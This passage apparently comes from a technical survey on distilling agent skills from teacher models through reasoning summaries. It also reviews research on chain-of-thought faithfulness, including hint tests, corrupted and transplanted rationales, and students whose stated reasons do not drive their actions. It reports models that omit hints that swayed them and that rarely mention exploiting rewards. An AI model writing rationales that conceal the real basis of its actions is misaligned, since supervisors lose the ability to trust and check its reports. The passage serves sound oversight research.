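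The summary, called a CoT-proxy, stands in for the teacher's chain of thought. The empty block is part of the input and adds nothing to the loss, so the student learns which action follows an empty block but does not learn to leave the block empty. Earlier steps in the history have the same format, so they don't show the student the teacher's full reasoning either.

During testing, the reasoning was switched back on. The software wrote only the marker that opens the reasoning block, and the student wrote its own reasoning before acting. This relies on the student applying what it learned in one format to another. Researchers had already found a harmful version of this effect in a 2025 safety study. They trained a reasoning model on narrowly harmful data with the reasoning switched off, and the model still behaved badly when they switched the reasoning back on.

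### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Training on a new task can damage abilities the student already has. To limit this, Kopiczko and colleagues had the untrained student answer 1,000 prompts about mathematics, general conversation and following instructions. They then mixed these saved responses into the training data, at 3 for every 17 teacher trajectories. The complete loss is

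−(1/Nₜ) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + (1/Nᵣ) Σ KL(p₀(· | hⱼ) ‖ p(· | hⱼ))

The first sum is the usual imitation loss over the Nₜ teacher tokens, where yᵢ is the correct next token and hᵢ the text before it. The second runs over the Nᵣ tokens of the saved responses. It compares the probabilities p that the student now gives to every possible next token with the probabilities p₀ that it gave before training. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

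KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σᵥ p₀(v) · log(p₀(v) / p(v))

Suppose the untrained student would continue a sentence with "Wait" 90% of the time and "So" 10% of the time. If training changes this to 85% and 15%, the penalty for that position is 0.011. A larger change, to 50% each, gives a penalty of 0.368. The penalty uses only the student's probabilities, so it also works with a teacher whose probabilities are hidden.

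### Results with open and closed teachers

The researchers used two environments. In AppWorld, an agent operates everyday applications such as Spotify and Venmo by writing code, and the test has 168 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software faults to repair. The open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, produced 270 trajectories for AppWorld and 250 for software repair. Its reasoning is fully visible, and it summarised that reasoning itself in at most two sentences per step. When summarising a thought, it had access to neither the task nor the action, so it could not invent a reason to fit the action.

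The closed teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For this teacher, the summaries were those that OpenAI returns with each response. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Training | 4 billion, AppWorld | 4 billion, SWE-bench | 32 billion, AppWorld | 32 billion, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Open teacher, actions only | 17.9 | 5.5 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Open teacher, full reasoning | 29.2 | 3.9 | 27.8 | 21.1 |
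| Open teacher, actions and summaries | 34.5 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 21.7 |
| Closed teacher, actions only | 35.1 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| Closed teacher, actions and summaries | 48.2 | 27.8 | 59.1 | 35.2 |

Action-only training on the open teacher's trajectories produced statistically significant gains for both students in both environments. Adding summaries produced a further significant gain in every case except the larger student on AppWorld, where the three kinds of training did not differ significantly.

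Full reasoning was significantly better than actions alone in two of the four cases: the smaller student on AppWorld and the larger one on SWE-bench. Summaries had the highest average in all four cases, but were significantly better than full reasoning only for the smaller student on SWE-bench. For the same student on AppWorld, summaries beat full reasoning by 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 11.5. The results show that summaries can replace the full reasoning, but only weakly suggest that they are better.

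The closed teacher solved 89.3% of the AppWorld test tasks, compared with 60.7% for the open one. Training on the closed teacher's actions alone raised the smaller student's score to 35.1%, about as high as training on the open teacher's actions and summaries together. Each teacher supplied 270 trajectories, so using a better teacher helped about as much here as adding reasons. Adding the closed teacher's summaries then raised the smaller student's score by 13.1 points and the larger one's by 14.7, and both gains are significant.

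The two teachers can't be compared this way on SWE-bench. The closed teacher's students trained on 2,970 successful trajectories, nearly twelve times as many as the open teacher's students, and the researchers trained each of them only once.

Kopiczko and colleagues did not try to recover the hidden reasoning. They note that a provider's terms of service may restrict training other models on its models' output, so a technically possible method may still breach a contract.

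### How the student's own reasoning changed

In this study, the teacher's median thought on AppWorld was 66 tokens, compared with 541 for the untrained 4-billion-parameter student. Because the teacher's reasoning was short, the experiment did not test whether small students can learn from long reasoning. If the teacher's full reasoning suited this student badly, length was not the reason.

Training on the full reasoning made the student write much like the teacher. Its median thought shrank to 70 tokens. Of its early thoughts, 85% began with "The user", as the teacher's usually did, and only 5% contained the word "Wait", down from 98% before training. This student also took more steps than the others and reached its context limit in about 20% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 3% for the student trained on summaries. On SWE-bench, the student trained on summaries reached the limit more often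 (53% against 44%) but still solved many more tasks.

The students trained without the full reasoning kept their own wording. After action-only training, the median thought was 219 tokens, and the first thought of a task was almost as long as before training, at about 4,600 tokens. Training on summaries shortened the median more, to 49 tokens, although some thoughts remained long.

The student trained on summaries wrote none in its 11,625 test responses. In training, a summary had always followed an empty block. At run time, the student filled the block with its own reasoning and then went straight to the action. Its gain over action-only training must therefore come from what it learned from the summaries. This agrees with the experiments in which rationales helped students that no longer wrote them.

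However, the student still needed to reason. With reasoning switched off, the 32-billion-parameter student's success rate on SWE-bench fell from 21.7% to 5.1%, while the untrained model's fell only from 5.8% to 4.2%. This is surprising, because an empty reasoning block followed by an action is closer to the format the student had trained on. The student evidently learned something about repairing software that it could use only after reasoning in its own way.

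### What the summaries contain and where they go

Kopiczko and colleagues varied the summaries for the 4-billion-parameter student on AppWorld, using the open teacher's trajectories throughout. The figures are averages of three training runs:

| Text added to the actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Summaries after the empty block, written by the teacher | 34.5% |
| The same, written by a 4-billion-parameter model | 36.9% |
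| The same, written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 27.6% |
| Summaries that belong to other steps | 23.0% |
| Explanations written after the fact, without the teacher's reasoning | 29.0% |
| Summaries inside the reasoning block | 23.4% |
| Full reasoning inside the reasoning block | 29.2% |

A summary has to match its step. When the researchers shuffled the summaries among all the steps, most of the gain disappeared, and on SWE-bench the student did worse than with actions alone. Wadhwa and colleagues had found that a rationale placed after the answer still helped when its words were out of order, but those words still belonged to the right question. A summary from another step may describe a different application or task.

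A small model can write the summaries. The 4-billion-parameter model did so in about 1% of the computing time the teacher needed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was less useful, partly because it failed to produce an acceptable summary for 12% of the steps.

Putting the same summaries inside the reasoning block lowered the success rate by 11.1 points. With the closed teacher, the rate fell from 48.2% to 33.9%. A student trained this way learns to replace its own reasoning with two short sentences. When the summary comes after an empty reasoning block, the student can learn from it and still reason at length before acting.

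The result for visible text is harder to explain. In the main experiments, the researchers kept only the action from the teacher's visible response. When they also kept sentences such as an announcement of the next step, action-only training brought the student to 4.6%, below its untrained score. With the closed teacher, the score fell from 35.1% to 5.6%. These sentences appear in almost the same place as the summaries and may contain similar information. Unlike the summaries, they have no markers around them, so the student may have learned to write them at run time. The researchers did not test this explanation.

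The penalty's effect also depended on which saved responses it used. Responses from outside AppWorld reduced the student's drift from its starting point by about 90% and slightly raised its success rate. When the penalty instead used the untrained student's own AppWorld attempts, it preserved the behaviour that the training was supposed to change. Success after action-only training fell to 7.3%, the same as before training, and success after training with summaries was only 8.3%.

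### Explanations written after the fact

The student reached 29.0% with hindsight rationales. The model that wrote them saw the task, the latest observation and the teacher's action, but not the teacher's reasoning. These rationales gave the student about two thirds of the benefit of real summaries. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that training on solutions written with knowledge of the answer made a student worse at mathematics.

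The results differ partly because the baselines differ. The 29.0% for hindsight reasoning compares well with training on actions alone, while Lee and colleagues compared hindsight solutions with solutions written without the answer. The closest equivalent to their baseline in the AppWorld experiment is the summary of real reasoning, and hindsight also did worse than that, by 5.5 points.

The main student in the mathematics experiment had little left to gain, unlike the AppWorld student, but this difference in baseline can't explain everything, because the mathematics student ended up below its own untrained score. The explanations were also placed differently. The mathematics student learned to write hindsight reasoning in its reasoning block, and then had to solve new problems the same way. The AppWorld student's explanations came after an empty block, so they did not directly teach it how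 to reason.

Finally, explaining an AppWorld step may not require a long derivation. It may be enough to say that the agent needs a password before it can log in. Knowing the action in advance does little harm to such an explanation.

For a shop with years of unexplained decisions by its clerks, this suggests adding short hindsight explanations outside the reasoning block. These would probably not work as well as a record of the clerks' real reasons. The experiment also used a capable teacher's actions, most of which probably had a sound reason that another model could guess. It is less certain that the clerks' decisions did.

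### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

Training without reasoning can also go badly wrong. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response explained the answer and then stated it, but had no separate reasoning. The researchers measured how often the models still wrote valid reasoning, defined as a complete, non-empty block that software can separate from the answer, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

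They tried several ways of representing the missing reasoning. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on new chemistry questions and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, in percent:

| Training | Chemistry, correct | Chemistry, valid reasoning | GSM8K, correct | GSM8K, valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| No reasoning block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
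| Empty block, included in the loss | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| Empty block, excluded from the loss | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Loss on the response only | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Reasoning added by GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

When the loss included the empty reasoning block, the model learned to leave the block empty. It stopped reasoning about chemistry altogether and also began skipping the reasoning on some mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems where it still reasoned, it was right 98.4% of the time, so it had not become worse at reasoning. Excluding the empty block from the loss prevented this problem. The remaining failures in chemistry were mostly cases where the model did not finish its reasoning, which was already common before training.

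The models that stopped reasoning about chemistry scored highest on it, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem. They may have done well because the training responses contained explanations, so a model that skipped its reasoning block could still work through the question in its visible response. An agent that has learned to write only a tool call could not do this.

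The reasoning from GPT-5-mini is also relevant to the dispute over hindsight, because GPT-5-mini saw the correct response before writing a short account of how to reach it. These accounts went inside the reasoning block. Qwen3-8B, the model that Lee and colleagues had damaged with hindsight solutions, did not get worse at school mathematics after training on them. Hindsight reasoning inside the block is therefore not always harmful. But the training questions were about chemistry, and Twist and colleagues did not compare these accounts with reasoning written without the answer.

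### Why the AppWorld students kept reasoning

The students in *CoT-Proxy* also trained with empty blocks but continued to reason, most likely because the loss excluded those blocks. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Twist and colleagues changed only whether the loss included the empty block and got opposite results. The AppWorld students were also Qwen models.

This precaution may not work for every model. Llama-R1-8B kept valid reasoning on 71% of chemistry questions when the loss included the empty block, but on only 54% to 62% when it did not. When the training data had no block at all, the model almost never reasoned. Olmo-3-7B often left its reasoning unfinished under every method. Training on GPT-5-mini's reasoning made this worse, and Olmo finished its reasoning on only 22% of mathematics problems.

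Three other differences may have helped the AppWorld students:

- The software opened the reasoning block for them, so they could not leave it out. Olmo's format does the same, however, and its reasoning still broke down.
- The penalty kept them close to their original behaviour on other prompts. It was probably not essential, because students trained without it still improved on AppWorld with their reasoning switched on, from 7.3% to 14.3% with actions and 29.4% with summaries.
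- They trained for only 128 updates on AppWorld, compared with about 2,000 in the chemistry experiment. Qwen3-8B was still reasoning on about 10% of chemistry questions after 400 updates and on none after 700. The updates are not equivalent, though, since each one on AppWorld covered 17 whole trajectories.

A direct test would repeat the AppWorld training with the empty block included in the loss and everything else unchanged. Kopiczko and colleagues did not run this test.

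The same problem may have affected Ishmam and Marino's web experiment, in which a Qwen reasoning model did much worse after action-only training. The actions may have suited the model badly, or the training may have taught it to stop reasoning. It is impossible to tell which from the success rate alone, so developers who train a reasoning model on actions should also count how often it still reasons.

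## When the stated reason is not the basis of the action

A student model that still writes out its reasoning before it acts can base the action on something other than the reasons it states. The same is true of the teacher model that supplied the training data, and of the clerk whose decision the teacher explained.

### Three links that can fail

Suppose the shop trains its student on two kinds of record. In one, the teacher handled the refund itself and wrote a thought before each action. In the other, a clerk handled it and the teacher added a hindsight rationale. Every rationale cites the 30-day limit. By chance, the customers with recent orders were also polite and had bought cheap items, so politeness, price and age all predict the recorded actions. Each row of the table shows a case in which one link fails and the other two hold:

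| Link that fails | Teacher acts on | Clerks act on | Student acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rationale and its own decision | Politeness | 30-day limit | 30-day limit |
| Hindsight rationale and the clerk's action | 30-day limit | Politeness | 30-day limit |
| Student's rationale and its own action | 30-day limit | 30-day limit | Price |

If the student applies the 30-day limit, its rationales truthfully explain its decisions to its supervisor, even if the rationales it learned from misrepresented the teacher's or the clerks' decisions. If the student acts on price, its rationales mislead the supervisor, even if every rationale in the training data was true.

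A developer can test the teacher and the student by changing the customer's tone or the price and running them again. The developer can't rerun a clerk's decision from last year, so they can only ask the clerk or compare similar cases in the log.

### Why training lets the student ignore its rationale

Training lowers the loss on the recorded action, whatever the student used to predict it. Let L(x) be the lowest average action loss that a student could reach from the situation alone, and L(x, r) the lowest it could reach by also reading the rationale. Extra information can't raise this minimum, so

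0 ≤ L(x, r) ≤ L(x)

In the refund data, the price alone predicts every action, so L(x) = 0. L(x, r) is therefore also 0, and reading the rationale doesn't help the student predict the action. The student can write rationales about dates, choose actions based on the price, and still reach the lowest possible loss on both.

Training pushes the student to use the rationale when the situation doesn't determine the action. Suppose the teacher refunds half of all damaged items and escalates the other half, with no pattern. A student that looks only at the situation can do no better than assign each action a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 per decision. If the rationale ends with "so I escalate", the student can bring the loss close to zero by reading the rationale. But the student needs only those three words, so it can ignore the reason that comes before them.

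A student may also rely on its rationale when it doesn't have to. Copying the decision from "so I approve" in the rationale is probably easier than finding a purchase date and a time limit in a long history and comparing them. The student's decision would then depend on its rationale, even if the teacher had made up the rationales in the training data to justify decisions it reached in some other way.

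Some evidence suggests that distilled models do rely on their reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, asked models multiple-choice questions and compared their answers before and after reasoning. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models' changes often corrected a mistake. These models were also much less certain at the start, so part of the difference may be that they are bad at answering without reasoning.

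### Inserting a hint

A researcher can add an influence to a prompt and check whether the model's rationale mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this test to Turpin, Michael and colleagues, who published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested ones, but their reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

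Young's version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the claim that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. For a refund agent, the hint could be the customer's tone.

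In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed rationale is not necessarily complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

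Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters explained very little of the variation. The two smallest models of known size, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, had rates of 56.9% and 60.9%.

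These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method, which counted a hint as acknowledged if certain keywords appeared and passed the remaining cases to three other models. The table gives the rates for both methods, in percent:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
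| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Models almost always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that their reasoning presented the professor's view as a basis for the answer only about half the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so it is not evidence that newer models are more faithful.

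In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their visible answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a teacher's reasoning is hidden and a developer trains a student on its visible explanations instead, the developer may get a much less complete account of the teacher's reasons.

Models may be especially likely to leave helpful hints out of their stated reasons. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A teacher that writes hindsight rationales is in a similar position, because the recorded action is a helpful hint.

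*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, which is one objection to the test. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for an answer, find a convincing one and choose the answer because of it. Its reasoning would then omit the opinion but correctly report the argument that decided the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it.

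Lewis-Lim and colleagues found signs that a rationale can influence an action without fully explaining it, and that it can also explain an action it did not influence. They stopped the reasoning after each step and measured the probability that the model gave to its final answer. In two distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the probability of the hinted answer often rose during reasoning that never acknowledged the hint, so the reasoning helped lead the model to that answer. In the reasoning models, the probability was high from the start and hardly changed, even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

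### Cutting or corrupting the rationale

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested directly whether a model's stated reasoning influences its answer. They cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others.

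To apply this to the refund agent, a developer lets it write "The order is 12 days old and the limit is 30 days, so I approve" and stops it before it acts. The developer can then:

- Delete everything after "12 days old". If the agent still pays, it did not need the rest of the sentence.
- Change 12 to 45, as in the earlier example, and also "approve" to "refuse". If the agent still pays, it has ignored its stated reason and conclusion.
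- Rephrase the sentence without changing its meaning. If the action changes, the agent depends on the wording.

An action can stay the same for a good reason. The database result is still in the agent's history, so a careful agent may notice that the order is really 12 days old. A changed action shows that the agent used the rationale, but the agent may also have used information that the rationale leaves out.

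In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-4's reasoning with random reasoning and found that the effect depended on the task. Its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% when multiplying three-digit numbers, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% when adding nine-digit numbers. GPT-4 needed its written steps to multiply but could produce its addition answers without them.

### Transplanting a rationale from another case

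A corrupted rationale may look so odd that the model treats it differently. Using reasoning that the model itself wrote in another situation avoids this problem. Okcu, Wang and colleagues ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The agent had to cross a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

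Okcu and colleagues took 396 pairs of decisions, A and B, that had ended in different moves. They gave the model the grid from A, followed by the beginning of its reasoning from B, and made it choose a move immediately. On average, it gave B's move a probability of 60% to 67% and A's move 13% to 17%. The result was similar whether they used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. The model mostly followed the reasoning from B rather than the grid from A.

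The equivalent for the refund agent is to insert its rationale for refusing a refund on a 45-day-old kettle into the case of the 12-day-old lamp. If the agent then refuses the refund, the rationale clearly influences its actions. But the refusal is also a serious mistake, because the database shows the correct date. When an action depends strongly on the rationale, the rationale is more informative about the action, but errors in it also do more harm.

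A single sentence could have the same effect. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning and added a claim that its second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The added claim gave no real reason for the move, so the model may have been following the conclusion alone.

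They also made the model choose a move at up to 80 points during its normal reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling about halfway through (median 49%). Clear statements of the move, where there were any, usually appeared hundreds of tokens after that. The first half of the reasoning may therefore have shaped the decision, but much of the second half came after it.

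The model's knowledge of the grid explained few of these changes. Okcu and colleagues asked it simple questions about its surroundings as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those cases. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it.

The gap in the study's title measures such failures. Okcu and colleagues used the model's internal representation to estimate its belief about its position, and its past moves to estimate the value it assigned to each position. The gap is the estimated value of the best available move minus that of the move the model made. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, so reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best ones under its estimated beliefs and values. All these results come from one model on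 one grid, and a forced choice may differ from the one the model would have made otherwise.

### Agents usually do what they say they will do

Researchers can also compare an agent's written decision with its action, without changing either. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) made this comparison for language models playing poker. A simple program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" flagged Claude Haiku 4.5 as acting against its stated decision 26.4% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. Most of these cases were errors by the program. For example, if a model wrote that it could call but that raising was stronger, the program could mistake calling for the model's decision.

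When Wang had the models state their decision on a separate line, they almost always carried it out. The mismatch fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite, and was 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

The decision did not always follow from the reasoning. In a further test, the models had to state their estimated chance of winning, the share of the final pot they would have to pay to stay in, the rule to apply and their decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was lower than the share, raise if it was higher by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the share at 0.167. It should have raised by the rule it had just written, but it called, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength".

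Haiku misapplied its own rule in 11.3% of its decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 lapses, it was more cautious than the rule, which suggests a preference for caution rather than trouble with arithmetic. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, the rate of misapplication fell by half.

A refund agent with this fault might write that the order is 12 days old and the limit is 30, decide to escalate "to be safe", and then escalate. The action matches the decision, but the stated rule did not determine it. A reader can spot this because the written reasoning contradicts the decision. Wang's comparison can't detect an agent that decides by price and then writes a consistent argument about dates, because its reasoning, decision and action would all agree.

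Mismatches between thought and action are similarly rare in software agents. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled each thought and action by hand in 120 trajectories from three agents that repair code. The action did not fit the thought in 1.4% to 3.7% of steps. For two of the agents, mismatches were clearly more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, at 3.5% against 1.0% for one agent and 4.8% against none for the other. In one attempt, an agent that had already found a plausible fix set out to refine it but submitted an empty one, and the confusion lasted from step 6 to step 38. Harder tasks may cause both mismatches and failures, so the figures don't show how many failures the mismatches caused.

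Neither study tested small students trained on a teacher's rationales. Cao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student wrote that its search had failed and then repeated the same search, which suggests that such students may act less consistently with their stated reasons.

### What distillation changes

Fu and colleagues tested distilled models for two kinds of influence. To measure the influence of the reasoning, they replaced it with random reasoning, as they had with GPT-4. To measure the influence of something irrelevant, they added "I think the answer is" and a wrong answer to the question. Ideally, a model's accuracy should fall in the first test and stay the same in the second. The table gives the number of tasks, out of six in arithmetic, mathematics and logic, in which each change significantly lowered accuracy:

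| Model | Main training | Random reasoning | Wrong suggestion | Ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The distilled models nearly always used their reasoning, which agrees with the results of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, but a wrong suggestion could also sway them. For the first two models in the table, which started from the same base model, distillation gave a higher average accuracy than instruction tuning (84% against 76%) but the same number of ideal patterns.

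The count depends on a threshold for statistical significance, and this makes small differences look large. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an effect of 2.2% of the possible maximum on addition tasks counted as no influence, while an effect of 2.3% on multiplication tasks counted as a failure. On average, the suggestion actually affected this model less (2.5%) than the instruction-tuned one (5.3%).

A second experiment supports the conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics data, one by distillation and one by reinforcement learning. The distilled copy did better than the other on MATH500, but worse when they added irrelevant numbers to each problem. It had learned to solve the problems, and also to use numbers that were irrelevant to them.

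### Ignoring a change in the evidence

Changing the evidence is another way to find out what an answer depends on. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter student model answer questions about scientific papers. They edited the fact that determined the answer, along with every passage that depended on that fact, and asked again. If the student uses the paper, its answer should change.

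They compared training on answers alone, training on a 30-billion-parameter teacher's reasoning that had led to correct answers, and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own reasoning and the teacher's probabilities serve as the training target. The figures are percentages, and the third column covers only questions that the student had answered correctly from the original paper:

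| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Kept the old answer | Claims supported by the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

The methods that most improved accuracy on the original papers also made the students least responsive to changes in those papers. Training on the teacher's reasoning increased the share of old answers by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for training on answers alone. The students learned to write reasoning that appeared to be based on the paper, even though their answers depended on it less than before.

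Xu and colleagues trace the problem to training data in which each question comes with only one paper. A student that already favours the right answer can reach a low loss without using the paper. The results of on-policy distillation fit this explanation. The method increased the share of original answers by about 5 points where the untrained student only weakly preferred them without seeing the paper, and by about 20 points where that preference was strongest.

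For a refund agent, this risk is probably greatest with the shop's rules. Purchase dates vary, so a student that ignores them will often be wrong in training. The 30-day limit is the same in every case, so the student can learn to apply it without using the rule it looks up. If the shop later shortens the limit to 14 days, the student may look up the new rule and still approve a 20-day-old order.

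### Better answers with less reliable reasons

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* examines whether the individual statements in a student's reasoning are true. The student, Qwen3-8B, learned from about 20,000 solutions to medical exam questions by a much larger DeepSeek model. Another model then judged each step of the student's reasoning for factual errors. Two clinical experts independently checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. The figures are percentages:

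| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, by majority of 64 attempts | 74.7 | 84.1 | – |
| Steps with an error, judging model | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Steps with an error, first expert | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Steps with an error, second expert | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

In one example, the student chose the correct answer both before and after training, but after training its reasoning confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Among questions that the student answered correctly both times, the rate of reasoning errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Filtering for correct answers would not have removed these rationales.

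Most of the improvement in answers came from questions that the student could already partly solve. Where the correct option had been its second most frequent answer, training often made that option the most frequent, which requires only a small shift in answer probabilities. Writing a sound medical argument requires knowledge that the student may not have, even though it had learned to sound like a teacher with that knowledge.

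Part of the problem came from solutions that the teacher wrote after seeing the correct answer, usually because it had failed to reach that answer unaided. These made up 4.3% of the solutions. Leaving them out reduced the increase in errors by about a quarter, on a sample of 500 questions. Lee and colleagues had already shown that such solutions can lower accuracy in mathematics, but here accuracy rose while the reasons got worse.

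The audit measured whether the steps were true, not whether the answer depended on them. A student can rely on a false statement and still choose the right option, so the errors do not show that it chose its answer first and then invented a justification. The trained student also had a weaker initial preference, as described earlier, settled on its answer slightly later, and changed direction more often as it wrote.

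The effect was smaller in larger students. The error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9% with 14 billion parameters and from 22.8% to 30.6% with 32 billion. In Mistral-7B, a weaker model that got fewer than half of the questions right before training, the error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%, apparently because the model had more basic medical knowledge to gain from the teacher. The error rate also didn't rise on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations closely tied to the answer. A refund rationale that compares one date with one limit is more like those explanations than like a medical diagnosis. The risk is greater when an agent has to explain why a damaged item does or doesn't qualify for a refund, because several of its claims could be wrong without changing the action.

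## Tying the reason to the action, and relying on it for oversight

Ordinary distillation doesn't force a student to base its actions on its rationales. Several groups have changed the training data or procedure to connect the two. Their results also bear on how much a supervisor can learn from a small agent's stated reasons.

### SCOTT: rationales that fit the answer

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for yes-or-no questions. Of these, 42% added no information beyond the question, and 37% did not justify the answer. A student trained on such text could learn to treat rationales and answers as largely unrelated.

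Their teacher, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters. It receives a few worked examples, a question and the correct answer, and writes a hindsight rationale. Ordinarily it would pick the most probable token at each position. In SCOTT, it also computes how probable each token would be if the answer were different. Let h be the examples, the question and the rationale so far, a* the correct answer, and a′ either a wrong answer or no answer at all. The correct answer makes a token t more probable by

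G(t) = log P(t | h, a*) − log P(t | h, a′)

and the teacher picks the token with the highest value of

log P(t | h, a*) + G(t)

Suppose the teacher is explaining an approved refund and has written "The order is". If the prompt gives approval as the answer, the next token has a 40% chance of being "for" (as in "for a desk lamp") and a 30% chance of being "12" (as in "12 days old"). If the prompt gives refusal, the chances are 40% and 5%. The token "for" then scores −0.92 + 0 = −0.92, and "12" scores −1.20 + 1.79 = 0.59. The teacher would normally continue with "for", but now it continues with the order's age.

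Three raters judged that 48% of the ordinary rationales supported the answer, compared with 58% when a′ was empty and 63% when it was a wrong answer. The raters often disagreed, and a rationale that supported the answer could still be poorly reasoned. One of the preferred rationales argued that a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure because they contain 0.5 g of sodium and the recommended daily intake is 2,400 mg. But 0.5 g is only about a fifth of that intake, which supports the opposite conclusion.

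### SCOTT: altered rationales and altered answers

To train the student, Wang and colleagues also gave the teacher a wrong answer, a′, as if it were correct, and had it write a rationale for that answer, r′. The student reads this counterfactual rationale and learns to give the wrong answer after it. With x for the question, the complete loss is

−log p(r, a* | x) − log p(a′ | x, r′)

The student never learns to write r′, only to follow it.

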